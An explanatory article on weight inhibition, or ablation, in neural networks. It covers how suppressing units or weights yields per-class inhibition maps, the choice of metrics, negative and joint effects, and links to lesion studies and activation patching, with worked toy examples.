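# Weight inhibition: finding which parts of a neural network handle particular inputs by suppressing them

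## What it means to inhibit a weight, and where the idea comes from

Weight inhibition is a method for finding out which parts of a trained neural network handle which inputs. An experimenter turns down or switches off some of the network's weights, runs the same inputs again, and records how the outputs change. If switching off one group of weights leaves the network unable to recognise handwritten fours but has little other effect, that group matters for fours. Repeating this for many groups of weights and many classes of input gives a table of effects, and a display of that table is called an inhibition map.

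"Weight inhibition" is not an established name, and no founding paper is known under it. The practice is common but has several other names. Machine learning researchers mostly call it ablation, while neuroscientists who study artificial networks tend to call it lesioning or silencing. Morcos and Barrett (2018) call it deletion in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, and the blog post *Exploring toy neural nets under node removal* uses the term "node removal". "Ablation study" also has a second meaning. Engineers often use it for removing one component from a system's design, retraining the system without it and comparing the results. Inhibition instead tests a single network that has already been trained.

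### A small image classifier

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. These pass through a first layer of 20 units, a second layer of 10, and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. The first two layers are called "hidden" because their values are neither the input nor the output.

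A unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, a number learned in training, and adds up the products. Many networks also add a constant called a bias, so the sum is *z* = *b* + Σ*w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the incoming values and the *w<sub>i</sub>* their weights. Meyes and colleagues left the biases out. A hidden unit then applies a rule called ReLU, which passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The number it passes on is its activation. The network has 15,980 weights, with 784 × 20 connections into the first layer, 20 × 10 into the second and 10 × 10 into the output.

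The weighted sum at an output unit is the logit for that digit, a raw score with no fixed scale. A final step called softmax turns the ten logits into ten probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*p<sub>k</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability. Training adjusted the weights over 100 passes through 60,000 labelled images, until the answers mostly agreed with the labels. The trained network classified 94.6% of 10,000 new images correctly, with accuracy ranging from 91.4% for eights to 98.4% for ones.

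The experimenter can print out all 15,980 weights, but doing so explains little. In a network with no hidden layers, the weights into an output unit can be arranged as a picture, since each belongs to a pixel. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets* does this for the unit that stands for zero. This doesn't work for weights between two hidden layers, which don't correspond to pixels. *Visualizing Weights* notes that researchers can observe every weight and activation, but that it is hard to determine what the values represent. Reading structure directly from the weights remains an active line of research, which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) pursue for language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Inhibition is a less direct method, in which the experimenter changes a weight and observes what happens.

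### Turning a weight down

The experimenter inhibits a weight *w* by multiplying it by a number *α* between 0 and 1. Setting *α* to 1 leaves the weight unchanged, while setting it to 0 stops the connection from carrying any signal.

Suppose that the digit network receives an image of a four and gives the logit 6 to "4", the logit 4 to "9" and zero to the other eight digits. Suppose also that one unit in the second hidden layer has an activation of 2 on this image, and that its weights are 1.5 towards "4", −1.5 towards "9" and zero towards everything else. The unit therefore adds 3 to the logit for "4" and takes 3 away from the logit for "9". Changing only these two weights has the following results:

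| Intervention | Logit for "4" | Logit for "9" | Probability of "4" | Probability of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 87% | 12% |
| Halve the weight to "4" | 4.5 | 4 | 59% | 36% |
| Remove the weight to "4" | 3 | 4 | 24% | 66% |
| Remove the weight to "9" | 6 | 7 | 27% | 73% |
| Remove the whole unit | 3 | 7 | 2% | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but any softmax classifier computes probabilities this way. In the third row, the probability of "9" rises from 12% to 66% even though its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 100%. An experimenter therefore has to say which output the effect refers to.

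The last row shows the most common form of the experiment, which suppresses whole units. Meyes and colleagues did this by setting all the weights leading into a unit to zero. In their digit network this is the same as removing the unit, because the network has no biases. A unit with a positive bias and no incoming weights would still send a constant signal. When they suppressed units in a much larger image network that did have biases, they set those to zero as well. *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* suppressed units more thoroughly in a network whose units feed back into one another, cutting a unit's connections to the inputs, the other units and the output.

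*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) states two conditions that make such a change informative about the original network. The experimenter should change only the value of the chosen component, leaving how the rest of the model computes unchanged, and the replacement value should carry no information about the input. Later activations will still change because they depend on what reaches them, and those changes carry the effect to the output. Zero is the simplest value that meets the second condition, but there are others, and the choice can alter the resulting map of which parts handle which inputs.

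The experimenter usually restores the original weights after the test, but some researchers want a lasting change. *SALVE* (2025) distinguishes temporary adjustments made while a model is running from permanent edits to its weights, and describes a procedure for finding a feature inside the network and then permanently editing the weights. An inhibition map could guide such an edit, but making the map does not require one.

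### Learned inhibition, dropout and pruning

In the example, the unit's weight towards "9" was itself inhibitory, in a sense of the word much older than this method. Some nerve cells quieten the cells they connect to, and negative weights have a similar effect in artificial networks. According to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative. This inhibition is learned, so it is part of the trained network and operates whether or not anyone is experimenting. Papers with "inhibition" in the title are often about this kind. For example, *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) examines how a vision network ensures that an image does *not* express some feature. ReLU makes this hard to study, because a unit outputs exactly zero whether its sum is slightly or far below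 zero. The paper therefore uses images that excite and inhibit the same feature at once.

The two senses of "inhibit" have opposite effects when an experimenter suppresses a negative weight, because inhibiting the weight stops it from inhibiting the unit it feeds. In the fourth row of the table, removing such a weight raised the score for "9", and the network gave the wrong answer even though every contribution to "4" was still in place. So a weight can help the network recognize one class by lowering the scores of others. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* describes an experiment that took this into account. The experiment sorted the networks' trained connections into four groups, according to whether the sending and receiving units were excitatory or inhibitory, and lesioned them systematically.

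Dropout resembles inhibition in its mechanics. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. At each training step, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen hidden units to zero, and the network keeps learning without them. Inhibition is applied after training to units the experimenter has chosen, and the network does not learn while they are suppressed. Gerg's *WeightScope* describes a tool that shares features with both. It displays all of a network's weights as one image, and a user can paint over a region to set those weights to zero during training. The user then sees how the network's overall error changes, without a breakdown by class.

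Pruning is harder to distinguish from inhibition because it can start from the same measurement. It permanently removes weights to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, while losing as little accuracy as possible. Optimal Brain Damage, an early pruning method from 1989 with a name taken from neurology, scored each weight by an estimate of how much the network's error would grow without it. Meyes and colleagues separate the two practices by aim, since they wanted to learn how knowledge is organised in the network. They also noted, however, that four of the 20 units in their first hidden layer made so little difference that they would be good candidates for pruning.

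Pruning methods commonly score a weight by its effect on the overall error, which can hide a large effect on a single class. If removing a unit from a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes made it misclassify every input from one class and left the other classes unaffected, total accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The unit would seem dispensable by that measure, but on a map with one column per class, it would be the most conspicuous entry in the affected class's column.

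### From brain lesions to networks

Long before there were artificial networks, neurologists inferred what a brain region does from what patients could no longer do after it was damaged. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke connected language disorders with damage to particular areas of the brain. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives a famous twentieth-century example, the patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied. After surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, he could barely form new memories. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming them.

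Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed each component of the speech recognition systems but still could not say how much each one contributed to the whole. The question is harder for trained networks because nobody designed their components.

The analogy offers a causal test. Brain imaging shows which regions are active while a person does something, but a region can be active without contributing. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, intervening on a system is supposed to separate the causes that contribute from things that merely vary along with them, which is why lesion studies remain authoritative even though brain imaging is available. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that other researchers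 call this weakness of imaging a "causality gap". The same problem arises in a digit classifier. A hidden unit may activate for every four because it receives the same strokes as a unit that contributes to the classification, even though its own output has no effect on the result.

Neurologists' causal evidence from brain damage has serious limitations. They rarely choose where the damage occurs. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the approach only quasi-experimental, because a patient may have had other problems before the injury, such as small unnoticed strokes. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* adds that the injured brain is plastic, so it has already begun to adapt by the time a clinician examines it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out that natural lesions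 with lasting effects are more often very large, which makes it difficult to tell which part of the damage caused those effects.

None of this applies to a trained network. The experimenter can copy it, silence one unit, test the copy on 10,000 images, restore the original weights exactly and repeat with the next unit, as often as computing resources allow. The intact network is a perfect control. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists a related advantage, that one can record the responses of every neuron in a network to as many stimuli as one likes, without laboratory work. Morcos and Barrett observe that neuroscientists cannot reach the precision that deletion experiments need.

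Unlike position in the brain, a unit's position in an ordinary fully connected layer has no meaning. The strip of cortex that governs movement is laid out as a distorted map of the body, with regions for its different parts. In a fully connected layer, swapping unit 3 with unit 17, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The rows of an inhibition map can therefore be in any order, and a cluster may reflect only how someone sorted them.

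### Response and reliance

A unit *responds* to an input if it is active on that input, which we can establish by observing its activity. The network *relies* on the unit if suppressing it changes the output. People often describe the aim of such maps as finding "the parts of the network that respond to an input", which doesn't distinguish these two properties, although they need different experiments.

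Much interpretability research has studied what the units in a network respond to. In 2017, MIT News reported on a system that traced a strong response in a high-level unit back to the pixels that caused it and matched those pixels with labels, such as those for textures, objects or scenes. This describes what the unit detects but doesn't show whether the classifier uses that information.

A unit can respond strongly to a category without being needed to recognize it. Morcos and Barrett compared "cat neurons", units active only for images of a single category, with units whose activity follows no obvious pattern, and found little relationship between how selective a unit was and how much damage its deletion did. But *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that when whole sets of face-selective units were lesioned, stronger activation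 went with a larger loss of recognition (a correlation of about −0.6, negative because performance falls). These results are compatible, because one cat neuron among many similar ones may be expendable even when the whole set is not. A strong response is therefore a reason to test a unit by deleting it, but doesn't by itself show that the network needs the unit.

*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* follows correlational evidence with a causal test. The study identified the 22 units whose activity best predicted where a simulated eye was pointing. It then lesioned those units and, for comparison, 22 units chosen at random. Without the random group, a drop in performance might show only that losing any 22 units is harmful.

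If the experimenter suppresses a unit by setting its activation to zero, nothing changes for an image on which the activation was already zero. In this version of the experiment, the network therefore relies only on units that respond. But a unit can respond strongly without the network relying on it, either because its outgoing weights are close to zero or because several other units send the same signal.

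### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose that silencing a unit destroys a network's ability to recognise fours. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes lesion evidence as showing that a unit is necessary for a function, here recognising fours. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* describes such a result as showing that the damage is *sufficient* to cause the deficit, but not that it is necessary, since damage elsewhere might do the same. The two descriptions are compatible, because if losing a part is enough to abolish a function, then the function needed that part.

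Silencing the part cannot show whether it could do the job alone. The unit for fours may be useless without a dozen others that feed it. To test whether a part is sufficient, the experimenter has to keep it and suppress the rest. A lesion that does no harm is also informative, because it shows that whatever remains is sufficient.

Some neuroscientists doubt that lesions can show even that a brain region is necessary for a behaviour. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein's argument that damage in one place can disrupt a distant part of the nervous system, so that circuitry that could produce a behaviour fails to do so. The paper agrees that lesions don't establish necessity when symptoms change over time, depend on context, or involve functions that more than one circuit can support. It accepts that they can when the link between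 lesion and symptom does not depend on time or vary across individuals.

A network with frozen weights meets the condition about time because it does not recover unless somebody retrains it. When Meyes and colleagues retrained their larger network after ablating it, most of the lost accuracy came back within one round. The condition about individuals is less certain to hold, because the same training procedure with different random starting weights can produce a network that divides the work among its parts differently. It is therefore safest to call a part "necessary" only for one trained network, on the inputs tested, with everything else left in place. Grobstein's worry about distant effects also applies, since silencing a unit can give later layers combinations of signals that did not occur in training.

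## How an inhibition map is computed

An experimenter makes an inhibition map in seven steps.

1. Choose the components to suppress, for example the units of one hidden layer.
2. Choose the inputs and sort them by class. For the digit network, these could be the 10,000 test images in ten groups.
3. Run every input through the intact network and record an output, such as the logit of the correct digit.
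4. Suppress one component by multiplying its activation by 1 − *s*. The strength *s* runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is ablation. (The earlier example called this multiplier *α*.)
5. Run the same inputs again and record the same output.
6. Subtract each new output from the intact one, and average the differences over each class.
7. Restore the component and move on to the next. At the end, display the averages in a grid with a row for each component and a column for each class.

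The number in each cell is the inhibition effect of component *u* on class *k*:

*E*(*u*, *k*) = (1/*n<sub>k</sub>*) Σ<sub>*x* in *k*</sub> [*m*(*x*) − *m<sub>u,s</sub>*(*x*)]

Here *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of inputs in the class, *m*(*x*) is the recorded output of the intact network on input *x*, and *m<sub>u,s</sub>*(*x*) is the same output with *u* suppressed at strength *s*. A positive effect means the output fell, so the component had been raising it, and a negative effect means the component had been lowering it.

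The subtraction goes back at least to the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, used it to compute the "relevance" of each unit, both to understand a network and to trim it. A unit's relevance was the network's error without it minus the error with it. This reverses the order in the formula above because lower error is better, so a helpful unit gets a positive score under both formulas.

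### The cost, and why experimenters group weights

A forward pass runs one input through the network once. Each input needs one pass through the intact network, which is reused for every comparison, and one pass with each component suppressed, so a map of *U* components and *N* inputs takes *N* × (*U* + 1) forward passes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) counts passes in the same way for a more elaborate measurement. It tests each component twice, once in the intact network and once with some other components already suppressed, which takes 2*U* + 2 passes over the inputs.

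The digit network has 30 hidden units, so mapping all of them takes 31 passes per image, or 310,000 for the test set. Mapping its 15,980 weights one at a time takes about 160 million passes, or some 2.6 trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. For larger networks, the computation soon becomes impractical. A network with 20 million weights, the size Gerg gives as an example for his display, would need 200 billion passes for the same number of images. At 10,000 passes a second, that would take more than seven months.

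Most of the entries would also be close to zero. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights in image networks, too many to inspect, and leaves open how much of the network's behaviour depends on them. Many small weights may have a large combined effect even if none has a visible effect alone.

Experimenters usually suppress weights in groups. The natural group is a unit, since multiplying its activation by 1 − *s* has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by 1 − *s*. In a convolutional layer, which applies each of its small sets of weights at every position in an image, the natural group is a channel, the output of one such set across all positions. In a language model, the group may be an attention head, which moves information from one word to another, or a whole layer.

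Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with large pieces of the network and then moving to smaller ones. Activation patching is closely related to ablation, but it replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. Starting with large pieces saves computation, but a layer may contain units with opposite effects that cancel when the experimenter suppresses them all.

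Groups of weights need not match the network's own units. *Visualizing Weights* combines weights mathematically into a few factors, which often account for much of the variation. However, a factor can mix unrelated or even opposite patterns, and it no longer lines up with the points where the network applies its activation function. Gerg's tool arranges weights along a curve that keeps neighbours close together on the screen, but a painted patch may include weights from several units, which makes its effect harder to attribute to any one of them.

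### A network small enough to check by hand

The following invented network has two inputs, four hidden units and two classes, A and B:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>)  
*h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>)  
*h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>)  
*g* = ReLU(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>)

logit A = 2 − 2*g*  
logit B = 1.5*h*<sub>3</sub>

The units *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are duplicates. Both have a weight of −1 into *g*, which has a bias of 1, so *g* is active only while *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> add up to less than 1. When *g* is active, it lowers the logit for A. Input *a* is (1, 0) and belongs to class A, while input *b* is (0, 1) and belongs to class B. The intact network classifies both correctly:

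| Input | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>3</sub> | *g* | Logit A | Logit B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | A (probability 0.88) |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | B (probability 0.82) |

Setting each unit to zero in turn gives these inhibition effects:

| Unit removed | On *a*: logit A | On *a*: logit B | On *b*: logit A | On *b*: logit B | New answer on *b* |
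|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| *h*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | tie |
| *g* | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A |

On *a*, every effect is zero, although *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are both active. Removing *h*<sub>1</sub> raises the weighted sum at *g* from −1 to 0, but ReLU turns both into zero, so the output doesn't change. Either duplicate alone keeps *g* at zero, so only suppressing both, which the next section covers, would show that the network needs at least one of them. On *b*, removing *g* raises the logit for A from 0 to 2, above the 1.5 for B, so the network gives the wrong answer.

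So far each class has had only one input, so no averaging was needed. Suppose that class A also contains a fainter input, (0.25, 0). The duplicates have activations of 0.25 each, so *g* is at 0.5 and the logit for A is 1. Removing *h*<sub>1</sub> raises *g* to 0.75 and lowers the logit to 0.5, an effect of 0.5. The average effect of *h*<sub>1</sub> over the two inputs is 0.25, although its effect is 0 on the original input and 0.5 on the fainter one. A map made only from strong, clear examples of a class can leave out units that matter for less clear ones.

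An average inhibition effect can also be near zero because positive and negative effects on different inputs cancel, so it helps to keep the effects on individual inputs as well. *Visualizing Weights* describes a similar cancellation in its method, which multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how units influence one another at a distance. High-frequency detectors excite some boundary detectors two layers later on some images and inhibit them on others, and the product of the weights is near zero.

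### Partial suppression

Ablation is the most common choice, but an experimenter can also suppress a component gradually and record how the output changes. On input *b*, suppressing *g* at strength *s* gives a logit for A of 2*s*, while the logit for B stays at 1.5. At half strength, the logit for A is 1 and the probability of B has dropped from 0.82 to 0.62, but the answer remains B until *s* passes 0.75.

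The suppression strength at which the network's answer changes distinguishes components that must stay near full strength from those that can be weakened a good deal before the answer changes. Partial suppression also keeps the activations closer to those of the intact network than full suppression does, but each strength tested requires another set of forward passes. At very small strengths, the measurement approaches what a gradient gives.

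The effect on the logit for A is proportional to *s* here because *g* feeds straight into the output. If the signal passes through another ReLU first, the effect may stay at zero as *s* increases and then appear suddenly, so an experimenter who tries only half strength cannot assume that full strength would have twice the effect.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Which unit matters more on input *b*, *h*<sub>3</sub> or *g*? The answer depends on the output recorded:

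| Output recorded on *b* | Intact | Without *h*<sub>3</sub> | Without *g* | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | *h*<sub>3</sub> |
| Logit B minus logit A | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | *g* |
| Probability of B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.38 | *g* |
| Correct answer? | yes | tie | no | *g*, unless ties count as wrong |

Removing *h*<sub>3</sub> takes away all the evidence for B, so B's logit falls by 1.5. Removing *g* doesn't change B's logit but raises the rival class's logit, which lowers the probability of B more than removing *h*<sub>3</sub> does. An experimenter who records only the correct class's logit will find that *g* has no effect on *b*, even though the network gives the wrong answer without *g*.

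Another weakness of a single logit, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that it has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every logit would change every number in a map of logits but leave the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises all the logits equally would therefore look important in such a map without affecting the answer.

Probabilities don't have this problem, but they distort the size of effects. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the answer does. If ten units contribute equally to an answer, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged on most inputs, and a weak unit may appear solely responsible for the answer on an input where the decision was close.

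In one example, GPT-2 medium, an early language model, completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As one layer after another is patched, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and barely moves elsewhere. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logits change only modestly, and then levels off. The layer that seems most important therefore depends on the measure used.

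Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case where measuring the answer's probability fails to detect a component. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed one name in the sentence, which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, and then restored the original activation of one head at a time. Restoring a head that works against the answer could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of their threshold for counting a head as important. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits revealed both heads. When they replaced all the names, the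 probability fell to 0.0005 and measuring it revealed neither head, but the logit difference still revealed both.

In an inhibition map, the problem occurs when probabilities are close to 100%. If the intact network gives the right class a probability of 99%, suppressing a component that works against that class can add at most one percentage point. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small today, but this limit applies to networks of any size because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

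The choice of metric can also change where a function appears to be located. One experiment tested where in a sentence GPT-2 XL, a larger model, handles facts about the sentence's subject. The effects at the last piece of the subject's name were 4.33 times as large as those at the middle pieces when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

Both papers prefer the logit difference. It ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally, and it registers changes too small to alter the answer. It can still mislead, because it shrinks whether the right answer's logit falls or the wrong answer's rises. Damage of any kind also tends to bring the logits closer together, so on an input that the network gets wrong, almost any harmful intervention may look like an improvement. Keeping the individual logits makes it possible to check for both problems.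 Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures every time, since this takes almost no compute compared with the forward passes.

A logit difference also requires a second class for comparison, and a classifier with ten classes has nine candidates. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean of all four. The paper explains that some components support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, as *g* does. In the toy network, subtracting the mean change gives *g* an effect of 1 on input *b* and *h*<sub>3</sub> an effect of 0.75, so *g* again has the larger effect.

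### Cutting a unit's incoming or outgoing weights

Setting a unit to zero is the same as cutting its outgoing weights. In the digit network, which has no biases, cutting the incoming weights does the same, but *g* has a bias:

| Intervention on *g* | Logit A on *a* | Logit A on *b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Cut the incoming weights, keep the bias | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the incoming weights and remove the bias | 2 | 2 |
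| Cut the outgoing weight | 2 | 2 |

On *a*, cutting the incoming weights leaves *g* with only its bias. Its activation rises from 0 to 1, the logit for A drops from 2 to 0, and the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting the outgoing weight changes nothing on *a*, because *g*'s activation is already 0. On *b*, the duplicates are inactive, so cutting their connections to *g* changes nothing, but cutting the outgoing weight produces the wrong answer.

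Cutting the outgoing weight therefore tests whether the network relies on *g*'s output. Cutting the incoming weights holds *g* at a constant 1, which tests whether it matters that *g* changes with the input. Fixing a unit at a nonzero value is a common technique, and the next section discusses its problems.

Partial suppression also has an uneven effect here. On *a*, multiplying the incoming weights by 1 − *s* makes the weighted sum at *g* equal to 2*s* − 1. Up to *s* = 0.5, this sum is zero or less and the logit for A does not change. The logit then falls to 1 at *s* = 0.75 and to 0 at *s* = 1.

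A unit in a real network usually has many outgoing weights, and suppressing the whole unit changes everything that depends on it. An experimenter can suppress one outgoing weight at a time to find which connection is responsible for an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a version of this for language models called path patching, in which a change to one component reaches only one chosen later component. Path patching can distinguish a component that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another component, as *h*<sub>1</sub> acts through *g*.

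### Negative effects

On input *b*, removing *g* gives an effect of −2 on the logit for A, which means that *g* was lowering that logit. This helps on *b*, where A is the wrong answer. On the fainter input (0.25, 0), A is the right answer, but *g* is at 0.5 and lowers its logit from 2 to 1. A negative effect therefore doesn't show whether *g* is useful unless the reader also knows the input's class and which output was recorded.

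Many maps have one column per class and record only the logit of that class. With inputs *a* and *b*, such a map of the toy network has a single non-zero entry, for *h*<sub>3</sub> on B, so the row for *g* is blank. To find *g*, the experimenter has to record the logit for A while giving the network an input from class B. For the digit network, this requires a table of ten input classes by ten logits for every unit. It takes no extra forward passes, because each pass already produces all ten logits.

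The display also has to preserve the sign, for example with a colour scale that is white at zero and uses different colours for positive and negative effects. If the scale begins at zero, *g* disappears again, and if it shows only the size of each effect, *g* looks like a unit that supports A.

Negative effects also complicate adding up the effects in a map. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some attention heads consistently lower performance on a task, so suppressing them improves it. A researcher who found half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones might seem to have accounted for the network's whole performance. One proposed remedy is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the full set of output probabilities has moved from the original. It counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether performance rose or fell, and it also picks up changes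 unrelated to the task.

### Learned inhibition and encoded absence

In the toy network, the weights from *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> to *g* are an example of learned inhibition. They matter on input *a* because they keep *g* at zero. Without them, *g* would be active and reduce the logit for A to zero. But setting *g* to zero on *a* has no effect, because it is already zero.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* examines inhibition in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One way to study what inhibits a unit is to collect the images that push its weighted sum furthest below zero. This works in the first layer, where those images look like colour-reversed versions of the ones that excite the unit, and people could learn to predict them. In later layers, the two sets seemed unrelated, and people could not learn to predict the inhibiting ones. ReLU outputs zero for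 any negative sum, so there is no reason for training to make the sum very negative. The paper argues that negative weights serve to suppress the unit on images that would otherwise activate it.

To find such images, the method estimates the contributions to a unit from gradients, adds up the positive and negative ones separately, and looks for images where both totals are large. One of the units studied detects curves. Some images contain a curve at the angle that excites it and another, elsewhere, at an angle that inhibits it. The two totals nearly cancel, so the unit's activation alone would not distinguish such an image from a plain patch of colour. A related abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argues that this kind of inhibition lets networks build units that respond selectively to many different features, and cites "virtual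 lesioning" of inhibitory connections as evidence.

A negative entry in an inhibition map may only cancel interference between unrelated features, and have no bearing on how the network tells two classes apart. A network can store more features than it has units by letting them share units, which is called superposition. Unrelated features then interfere with one another, and negative weights can cancel the interference. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* reproduced this in small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each output received contributions only from its own input, but with 10 or fewer, outputs also received positive and negative contributions from unrelated inputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images tended to produce large contributions of both signs for many different units, which fits this explanation.

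There is better evidence that the absence of a feature can count in favour of a class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs negative weights from whatever detects the concept, and something else to activate it when the concept is missing. This can be another feature, an average over the previous layer, or a bias. For example, the unit *g* has a bias that activates it, and the presence of *x*<sub>1</sub> switches it off.

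To look for encoded absence in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the final layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, but 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the channel least. The difference in effect between these patches and random ones was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 units of a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. These counts show how common the suppression is, but a significant effect on a channel may be too small to matter for the network's answer.

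Hesse and colleagues also tested how inhibition affects the network's answers. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted in eight of the patches that activated it least. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they let the patches only lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Inhibition still had an effect, but much of the original 84% probably came from the added evidence. They consider their estimate of inhibition's effect conservative because they chose the patches using a single channel.

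Encoded absence seems most useful for telling similar classes apart. Hesse and colleagues show a channel that helps ResNet-50 recognise border collies, and patches from a related breed, the Leonberger, suppress it. The network may then still classify a dog with a partly hidden snout as a border collie, provided nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger. These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers selected them by hand and the channels also respond to other things.

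Methods that display only positive contributions to the correct class miss all this. If the absence of a feature supports a class, the feature will rarely appear in images of that class, so there is nothing to highlight. Hesse and colleagues instead compute contributions to a class on images from *other* classes, where the feature is present and contributes negatively. Computing an inhibition map requires the same step. In the toy network, this meant recording the logit for A on input *b*.

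They also found that overlooking absences can cause problems in practice. They trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. The network learned to rely on the patch. Penalising any contribution of the patch to the "benign" score raised average accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when they put patches beside malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% of those lesions correctly, because the patch still lowered the "malignant" score. Penalising that negative contribution as well raised the figure to 43%.

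## How joint suppression and replacement values change the map

Two experimenters can draw different maps of the same network if one suppresses units one at a time and the other in groups, or if they set suppressed units to different values, which need not be zero. Both maps can be correct because the experiments measure different things.

### Duplicates and units that work together

On input *a*, removing either of the toy network's duplicates, *h*<sub>1</sub> or *h*<sub>2</sub>, alone leaves the logit for A at 2. Removing both raises *g* from 0 to 1, and the logit drops to 0. The joint effect is therefore 2, while each single effect is 0.

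The reverse happens in a network that needs two units together. Suppose the logit for A were 2 × ReLU(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 1). With both units at 1, the logit is again 2, but removing either one lowers it to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The map therefore assigns each unit an effect of 2, and the two entries add up to 4, even though removing both units lowers the logit by only 2.

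The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is called the interaction:

*I*(1, 2) = *E*(1 and 2) − *E*(1) − *E*(2)

The table compares these two networks with a third, in which the units' effects add up. The last column gives each unit's Shapley value, explained below.

| Logit for A | Remove *h*<sub>1</sub> | Remove *h*<sub>2</sub> | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
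|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 2 × ReLU(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) (duplicates) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> (additive) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × ReLU(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 1) (both needed) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

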